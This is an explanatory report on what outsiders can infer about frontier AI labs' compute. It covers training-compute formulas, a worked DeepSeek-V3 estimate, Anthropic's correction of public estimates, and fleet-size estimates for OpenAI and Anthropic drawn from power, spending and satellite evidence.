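# What outsiders can know about frontier AI labs' use of computing power

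## What does a frontier lab use computing power for, and who can see it?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. *AI Chip Users* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI had the most computing power among them in 2025 and 2026. Frontier labs use many specialised processors (AI chips, or GPUs) to do research, train models and run the finished models for customers. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time, the electrical power the chips draw, or money.

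A lab can measure its own compute use closely, because its staff and software assign each job to particular chips and can log what ran where and for how long. The public sees a few totals, such as a quarter's spending or the electrical capacity of a fleet of chips, and has to estimate the rest. Estimates for individual models can be off by a factor of 30 or more, as Bachler notes in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026). In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), Ritchie writes that half the models that belong on Our World in Data's chart of training compute are missing for lack of even a rough estimate, and that most of the missing ones are frontier models.

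### The uses, roughly in the order a model gets made

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) argues that the run that produces a named model is only the last step of a long search. It argues that most of the research is therefore missing from most people's picture of compute use, which includes only training a model and inference (running a trained model to get output from it).

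The search consists of experiments. A researcher with an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or a different mix of training text, trains one small model with the change and another without it. If the change helps, the lab tries it at a larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The large experiments run across many machines at once, and a person or program has to watch them for signs of failure.

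Even small experiments can take a lot of computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to training methods used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. For each one, he estimated how many operations went into developing it and how fast the developers' hardware was. Among the innovations that took significant resources, these requirements doubled every year. Labs also train whole models that they never release. Together, these experiments and unreleased models account for most of the spending on research compute, at least at the three companies Denain and Wu could examine.

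Labs also use compute to generate synthetic data, which is text, code or worked solutions that one model produces for another to train on. This work is hard to classify because the chips are running inference, as they would for a paying customer, but the purpose is to build a model. It counts with chatbot traffic if jobs are grouped by what the chips do, and with research if they are grouped by purpose.

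Pretraining comes next, as the first stage of the main run. The developer passes an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when lawmakers were drafting the EU AI Act. Since then, developers have come to rely much more on synthetic data, on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and on the training stages that follow pretraining.

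The training that follows is mostly reinforcement learning, or RL. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this description comes from inside a lab. Producing the attempts, known as rollouts, is again inference and takes up a large part of the chip time in RL.

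Labs also use computing power to evaluate what their models can do, by running them on test tasks. This took little computing power when the tasks were short questions, but it takes much more when they are jobs that take a person hours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, covers 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. It compares the time each task takes a human with the fewest tokens (fragments of text, the unit in which models read and write) that any AI agent needed to solve it. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens. An evaluator with a fixed token limit will therefore run out on the longest tasks first, and may underestimate the model.

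Internal inference means running models for the lab's own staff, agents and experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for how labs could report their compute, includes evaluations, internal coding agents and RL rollouts in this category. The category therefore overlaps with two of the uses above, and a reader comparing "training" and "inference" figures from two labs needs to know where each lab counted its rollouts. Coding agents, the newest of the three, are AI systems that write and run code, including the code for further experiments, and one agent can start a job that starts several others.

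External inference means running models for customers, whether they use a website, a desktop program or an API (a connection that lets their own software call the model). What belongs in this category is not always clear, because labs also run smaller models alongside the main one to check requests for misuse, and some of what customers type and receive may be used for training.

The rest of the fleet is idle: spare machines waiting to replace broken ones, machines that are down, and new racks that nobody has switched on yet. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of how a lab might divide its compute. Research that makes models more capable takes 64%, other research 4%, customers 19%, misuse checks 4%, idle chips 7%, and customer traffic that the lab also trains on 2%. These figures aren't measurements, but they show why a fleet's total size is a poor guide to how much of it is used to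 build the next model.

### From operations to chips, days and dollars

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. (FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a measure of speed.) A GPU-hour is one chip in use or reserved for one hour. Converting FLOP to GPU-hours requires the chip's rated speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed that does useful model arithmetic. Utilisation is always well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

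Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip with a rated speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and suppose 40% utilisation:

- Useful speed of one chip: 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
- Useful work in one hour: 3.96 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds = about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP.
- Chip time: 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) = about 70 million GPU-hours.
- Duration on 100,000 chips: about 700 hours, or 29 days.
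- Cost at $2 per GPU-hour: about $140 million.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Denain and Wu, who use the same formula, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35%. The run in the example costs about $120 million with their most favourable values and about $560 million with their least favourable. They assume lower utilisation for RL, because generating text uses the chips' arithmetic units less fully than pretraining does. At 10% utilisation, the same 10^26 FLOP would need about 280 million GPU-hours. Experiments also waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on pretraining, and a lab's spending will be divided differently from its FLOP.

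The rated speed also depends on the number format. The figure of 9.89 × 10^14 is for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the same chip twice as fast for less precise 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If a developer trained in 8-bit and kept utilisation at 40%, the training run in the example would take 35 million GPU-hours. An outsider who guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of two, even if everything else in the estimate is right.

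Labs rarely own a single kind of chip, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. On this measure, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 is about 0.66 times as fast. The 100,000 H100s in the example would therefore match the rated speed of roughly 43,000 TPUv7s or 152,000 Trainium2s.

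Two fleets with equal H100-equivalents can do different amounts of work, because the measure is based on chips' rated speed. Denain and Wu take the H800 as the standard chip for the Chinese companies in their study. It has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so they assume lower utilisation.

Computing capacity can also be measured by the electrical power the hardware draws. Epoch AI estimates about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 100,000 H100s draw around 145 megawatts before cooling.

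Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The $140 million run in the example would be under 2% of that. Someone who knows only the total can't tell whether the quarter included no such runs, one, or ten.

### Who holds which records

The lab has by far the best records. Dean and Larsen propose a database in which it could log who started each job, which type of chip it ran on, how many GPU-hours it took, and which model and data it used. Labs may not keep all of this in that form today. But Ritchie argues that they must already know each model's training compute, since they need it for regulatory reporting, and could publish it the same day. Chan and colleagues likewise consider the distribution of compute relatively straightforward for a company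 to track. Anthropic has shown that a lab can publish at least a snapshot, by including a breakdown of its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Counting hours of computing is easier than deciding which of them were "safety research". That decision takes judgement, and Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot precisely define work that makes models more capable.

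OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so their suppliers also know something about how much computing power they use. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave and SpaceX during the year. To bill a customer, a supplier has to know how many chips it provided, of what type and for how long, but not whether the customer used them for pretraining or for a chatbot. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models through their own services. Epoch AI notes that the developer may not control the compute behind those sales, so the supplier may know more about it than the lab does.

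Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each get their compute from a parent company, which decides how much they receive. A published total for the parent can therefore mislead. For example, a large part of Google's fleet goes to outside customers or other parts of Google, so the fleet's size is a poor guide to DeepMind's share.

Investors see financial figures and sometimes power capacity. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, and in a memo to its investors it also estimated Anthropic's, though that estimate is a rival's guess and should be treated as one. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose more to everyone. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it expects to spend over $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and that it lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic's spending exposes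 AI's profit problem*, 2026). Readers can learn very little from these figures about what the chips were used for.

Financial auditors can check a lab's spending totals against its contracts and invoices to establish that it spent what its accounts record. In an ordinary audit, they have no reason to count FLOP or to ask whether a computing job the lab labelled as safety work was actually safety work.

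Governments have some information that the public lacks. According to Ritchie, "a handful" of regulators can see training compute. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of how labs divide their compute, perhaps publishing only industry-wide aggregates, so that officials could track the split without exposing any one company's plans.

### Why outsiders want the figures

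The most immediate reason for outsiders to count a model's training compute is legal. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and outsiders can't tell whether a model is above that threshold without a reasonably accurate count of the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it.

Others want to know how fast AI is likely to advance. Bachler distinguishes between progress that comes from more compute and progress that comes from "know-how", meaning better methods. More compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build. Better methods aren't limited by construction time, so if they account for most of the progress, capabilities could jump with little warning. Telling the two apart requires the compute figures. How labs divide their compute between uses matters here too, particularly to people who want development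 to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that labs should regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. A lab that had agreed to cut back its research could then prove that it had done so.

Compute figures also bear on labs' promises about safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week and uses the company's own definition of safety work. If the company reported 10% next year, an outsider without access to the underlying records could not tell whether it had done more safety research or had broadened its definition.

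## How do outsiders estimate the compute behind one training run?

The compute used in a single training run is easier to estimate than a lab's total compute use, because the amount of arithmetic depends on a few numbers that some developers publish. Occasionally a developer publishes the run's total. More often, analysts have to calculate it, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran.

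### The two formulas

For a language model, analysts count operations like this:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters count. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

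The hardware formula starts from the machines instead:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ chips × seconds × rated speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of models, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image model, from chip time. OpenAI had reported roughly 2,500 days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's rated speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Multiplying the chip time by the rated speed and the utilisation gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Both assumptions are reasonable, but OpenAI had not confirmed them.

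Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware formula usually requires guessing utilisation, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. Counting is also inexact, because the "6 ×" shortcut leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to each other, and the omitted part grows with the length of text the model handles at once.

### DeepSeek-V3, worked both ways

DeepSeek published the inputs for both formulas in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s.

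- Counting operations: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Chip time at full rated 16-bit speed: 2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s = about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Implied utilisation: 3.3 ÷ 9.5 = about 35%.

That is within the usual range, so the two sets of figures fit together. There is a complication, though. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's rated speed is twice as high, and against that speed the utilisation is only about 17%. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours and the number format, but not the token count, would probably have assumed normal utilisation and got an answer two or three times too high. Other plausible mistakes are much worse:

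| What the outsider assumes about V3's pretraining | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| All 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Reported GPU-hours, 16-bit speed, 30–50% utilisation | 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 |
| Reported GPU-hours, 8-bit speed, 30–50% utilisation | 5.7–9.5 × 10^24 |
| 37 billion active parameters, 20 tokens for each | 1.6 × 10^23 |

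The last row uses the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, which puts the most efficient amount of training text at about 20 tokens per parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the same rule to all 671 billion parameters and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the true number. Its estimate for the whole run is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported. This close agreement depends on using total parameters to estimate the tokens and active parameters to count the operations. Using active parameters for both would have given an estimate 20 times too low.

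Some people doubted that DeepSeek had used so little chip time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions these doubts and compares V3's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. The way the two models use their parameters helps explain the gap. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The counting formula therefore predicts roughly 11 times the compute, which matches the difference in GPU-hours.

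None of this proves that DeepSeek's numbers are correct. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the token count and the GPU-hours. If the real chip time had been three times the reported figure, utilisation would have been about 12% of the 16-bit speed, which would be poor but possible.

### What the $5.6 million left out

The best-known number in DeepSeek's report is its cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and all later training for $10,000. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so it didn't actually pay this rental cost.

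DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of developing the R1-series reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek distilled into V3.

A rival starting from nothing could not have built DeepSeek's V3 for $5.6 million, because it would first have had to learn what DeepSeek learned from its experiments. Many readers nevertheless took that figure as the cost of developing a frontier model, and even careful comparisons can give this impression. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with an estimated $50–100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and calls V3 "significantly more cost-efficient". That may well be true of the two runs, but the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate.

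The cost of those experiments is unknown. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs accounted for about 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, the research compute behind V3 would have cost roughly $25–58 million. The estimate also depends on the assumed rental price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* priced nearly the same amount of chip time at $2.9 million.

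### When the developer publishes neither set of inputs

Most frontier developers don't publish parameter counts, token counts or chip time. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to use secondhand reports to roughly estimate what hardware OpenAI used and for how long. It labels such estimates "Speculative", which means there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 31 in either direction. The factor is 10 for "Likely" estimates and 3 for "Confident" ones. A Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore ranges from about 3 × 10^24, roughly the compute used to train V3, to about 3 × 10^27.

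Benchmark scores can narrow the range a little. Epoch AI takes models with known training compute and, for each of many tests, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to match a closed model's scores. A developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so this approach overestimates the compute behind its model. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. It also excludes these estimates from any study of how scores depend on compute, because the estimates are themselves derived from scores.

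Prices and cluster sizes are less reliable evidence. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used them to make guesses about Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The price of a token, minus a plausible profit margin, suggests how much chip time the token takes, which in turn suggests how many parameters are active. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov recalls estimating 650 billion active parameters, with 120 training tokens for each. That makes 78 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the counting formula. Nesov's guess also corresponded to about 50,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they would need about three months, which is a believable length for a training run.

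Each step in this chain is plausible, but the errors compound. Because the token count is a multiple of the parameter count, an error in the parameter count enters the calculation twice. If the model is half as big as Nesov thought, it needed a quarter of the estimated compute.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and reused models

Both formulas suit pretraining best. That limitation mattered little for V3, because post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, less than 0.2%. Labs now do far more reinforcement learning, for which the counting formula requires separate counts of the tokens generated and the tokens trained on. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six more. The two counts can be very different because a lab may discard many of the attempts.

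Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the lab trains it on 2 trillion of them. Generating the attempts takes 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on the 2 trillion tokens takes 4.4 × 10^23. An analyst who knew only about the training tokens would miss more than 60% of the total compute.

The hardware formula is less reliable for RL, where utilisation is lower and harder to guess. Denain and Wu put it at 5–20% in their main text, but the simulation in their appendix uses 1–10%. The same chips running for the same number of hours would do 20 times as much arithmetic at 20% utilisation as at 1%.

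In distillation, a model learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. An estimate of the compute behind the first model's training run leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and generate those answers. The teacher sometimes belongs to a competitor. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu. Claude's side of those exchanges used Anthropic's chip time, so it wouldn't appear in MiniMax's.

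Developers also build several products on one pretrained model, known as a base model. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in a new model's total and records later fine-tuning separately. This works for a single model, but adding up the totals for three models with the same base counts its pretraining three times. When it forecasts how many models will pass a given amount of compute, Epoch AI instead treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

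Outsiders often can't tell which closed models share a base model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, based on figures the company released in December 2026. A shared base is one possible explanation. Before the figures came out, an analyst could easily have counted three separate pretraining runs.

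### Developers are telling outsiders less

In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable base models in Epoch AI's dataset had a value for training compute, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Some of those values were Epoch AI's own estimates, so fewer than 44 developers may have published a figure. Since 2010, the number of models with a value had grown by 18% a year, and the total number by 12%. If both trends had continued, 61 of 88 models, or about 69%, would have had a value in 2025. That share looks too high given Ritchie's finding that half the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart, though the two collections may not cover exactly the same models.

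The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on what they publish, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies in 2025, so these changes may explain part of the fall.

### Anthropic's correction

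On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X and said that many of the models used far less. backslashN notes that McCandlish also clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning.

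Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a note from the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom the company had contacted about an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told him that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The cost is the most useful detail because it allows an estimate of the compute. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that's about right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than five times as much compute as Sonnet 3.7.

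Nesov gave no error range for the estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov cut the active parameters to 450 billion and the training tokens to 60 per active parameter, and assumed 16-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. The counting formula now gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure. This fits Anthropic's statement, but so would many other combinations of parameters and tokens, because the company published neither count. It also didn't list which models were below 10^26. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may be above that threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 as well.

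Epoch AI's error ranges are wide enough to allow for a correction of this size. If Nesov's original estimate had been labeled "Speculative", its range would have been about 10^25 to 9 × 10^27, with the revised figure well inside. But a wide range is meant to cover errors in both directions, and Kaplan complained that the public estimates were typically wrong in the same direction, which suggests a shared mistake. Estimates would err this way if they relied on benchmark curves fitted to older, less efficient models, or if they assumed that a lab uses its biggest cluster for every run. Kaplan didn't name any particular estimates, so outsiders can't work out how large the average error was or which method caused it.

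Forecasts of how many models will cross a legal threshold could have the same bias. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Anthropic's statement can't refute these forecasts, because they cover every developer. But it does mean that outsiders can no longer assume a new model from a leading lab is above 10^26 FLOP.

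Nesov has also lowered a forecast of the compute for Anthropic's next big pretraining run from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit. The company has delayed the run until January 2027.

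## How do outsiders estimate a lab's total computing capacity?

A lab can keep a training run's token count secret, but it can't easily hide its chips, because they involve sales, bills for their use, and large buildings that draw hundreds of megawatts. Epoch AI combines all three kinds of evidence to estimate how many H100-equivalents each of five frontier labs had available at the end of 2025.

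### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's capacity is the easiest to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, reports 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025.

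The first step is to decide whether the 1.9 GW is the power drawn by the computing equipment alone (IT power) or also includes cooling and everything else on the site. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, which is how the industry usually quotes capacity. If OpenAI meant the whole site, the fleet is up to about 30% smaller. After small adjustments for rounding and possible inaccuracy, the median estimate of IT power is 1.95 GW.

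Epoch AI then estimates the mix of chips, which OpenAI didn't disclose. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, to allow time for installation. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips and rented them on multi-year contracts, so older chips stayed in the fleet. In Epoch AI's invented example, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s at 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60% of the total wattage of the chips sold, so 60 of OpenAI's 100 new megawatts go to H100s.

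Then Epoch AI divides the power for each type of chip by the power one chip needs, which is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A GB200 is rated at 2.53 times the speed of an H100, so it does more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts could power either 1.34 million H100s or enough GB200s to match the computing capacity of 2.36 million H100s.

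Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, which is between the two. To find the margin of error, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, and 90% of the results are between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

### Checking the answer against the bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI uses the annual totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year, then divides that rate by the going price of a GPU-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

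A rough calculation shows why the two methods agree. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate from Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2024 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, which is 7.9 billion GPU-hours. Dividing $16.3 billion by that gives about $2.07 per GPU-hour, a believable price. Epoch AI points out in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the agreement also makes it more likely that OpenAI was quoting IT power.

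The methods agree less well for 2024. The power method gives 384,000 H100-equivalents (276,000 to 485,000), while the spending method, based on $6.8 billion, gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000), about a third more. Rounding affects the 2024 power estimate more, because an error of 0.05 GW is 8% of that year's 0.6 GW but under 3% of the later 1.9 GW, though this doesn't explain the whole difference. The spending method also requires an assumption about how quickly spending rose within each year, which matters a lot when the fleet is quadrupling. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more. The two estimates are consistent because their intervals overlap so much, but any growth rate that starts from a 2024 figure is uncertain.

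### Anthropic: a rival's memo and a small bill

Anthropic hasn't published a comparable series of power figures. The best available number comes from OpenAI, which put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW in an April 2026 memo to its investors (Quartz, 2026). That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's draft prospectus later listed $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Using that figure raises the ratio only to 45%.

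OpenAI was trying to convince investors that it had a structural lead, so it had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity. An understatement wouldn't explain why Anthropic's bill looks small for its capacity, though, because the bill would look even smaller if Anthropic had more than 1.4 GW.

Timing explains part of the gap. The power figure is for the end of the year, while the bill covers the whole year, so a lab that added most of its chips late would end the year with many chips but a modest bill. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. That leaves about $2.95 billion, or 40% of the year's total, for the last quarter. But OpenAI was also growing fast, so its spending in the last quarter must also have been well above its quarterly average.

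Anthropic may also have paid less for each unit of compute, because much of its fleet consisted of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's median estimates put the fleet at 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million a year later. If it grew steadily between those dates, Anthropic's $7.33 billion works out to about $1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, 28% less than OpenAI's $2.07. That discount is plausible, and it would be smaller if most of the growth came late in the year. But this calculation can't establish whether Anthropic paid less, because Epoch AI derived the 209,000 figure from spending.

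Epoch AI also mentions differences in power efficiency. Amazon's Trainium2 provides about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. But OpenAI still had many older Nvidia chips, so the two companies' fleets are almost equally efficient, at about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Anthropic and 890 for OpenAI. Efficiency therefore explains very little of the gap. The remaining possibility is that the memo and the bill counted different things, which outsiders can't check.

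Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memo, with wider margins than for OpenAI. Multiplying a median of 1,377 megawatts by 865 gives the 1.19 million. The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million.

Both methods became harder to apply to Anthropic in 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company now runs its models on AMD's chips as well as Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's, so a gigawatt or a dollar could correspond to many different mixes of hardware. Prices also vary more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, whereas Epoch AI assumes Meta was paying $1.20 to $1.50 on its long contracts in late 2025. Anthropic rents from SpaceX too, possibly at a similar premium. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill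 of just under $10 billion would pay for about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour, or about 1 million at $4.50.

### What satellites, permits and power connections add

Outsiders can gather evidence about individual sites without relying on what a lab or its rivals choose to disclose. Satellite images show when buildings go up and when cooling equipment appears, and the amount of cooling limits how much power the chips inside can draw. Building permits describe what a developer plans to build, often including backup generators. Applications for grid connections show how much electricity the developer wants. Permits and applications come well before the chips arrive, so they are better evidence of what a site could hold than of what is running there.

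Data on a single site can help outsiders estimate a lab's total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centres for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s and drawing over 600 megawatts. Epoch AI counts Anthropic as the campus's only or main user because news reports widely say Amazon built it for Anthropic. Amazon also has a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which at least one industry analyst assigns to Anthropic, though the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium at the two sites, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. A total above 1 million H100-equivalents is therefore believable even without relying on OpenAI's memo.

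The campus also helps outsiders estimate the chip mix. Indiana's 600 megawatts would be 43% of a 1.4 GW fleet, and adding Mississippi would bring the share to about 62%. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 made up 35% to 70% of Anthropic's power. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimated fleet by only 15%.

Satellite images are especially useful for working out when capacity was added. SpaceX's filings give about 1 GW for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee at the end of March 2026, but no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate that in January the newer of the two, Colossus 2, still had only its first 110,000 Blackwell chips. This evidence and SpaceX's chip counts make the estimate for SpaceXAI the most precise of the five.

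However, an image can't show who is using the chips. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has at least 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX in May 2026, the site would have looked the same from above before and after the deal.

It's also getting harder to infer chips from buildings. Anthropic now leases data-centre space early and chooses the hardware later, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), so the chip type for a half-built site may not be settled yet. Some of the planned sites will burn gas to generate their own electricity, so records of grid connections could miss much of their power.

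### Labs inside larger companies

Outsiders know a fair amount about how many chips Google and Meta own, but very little about the share used by their labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation, so Epoch counts about 69% of them, or 3.42 million, as running.

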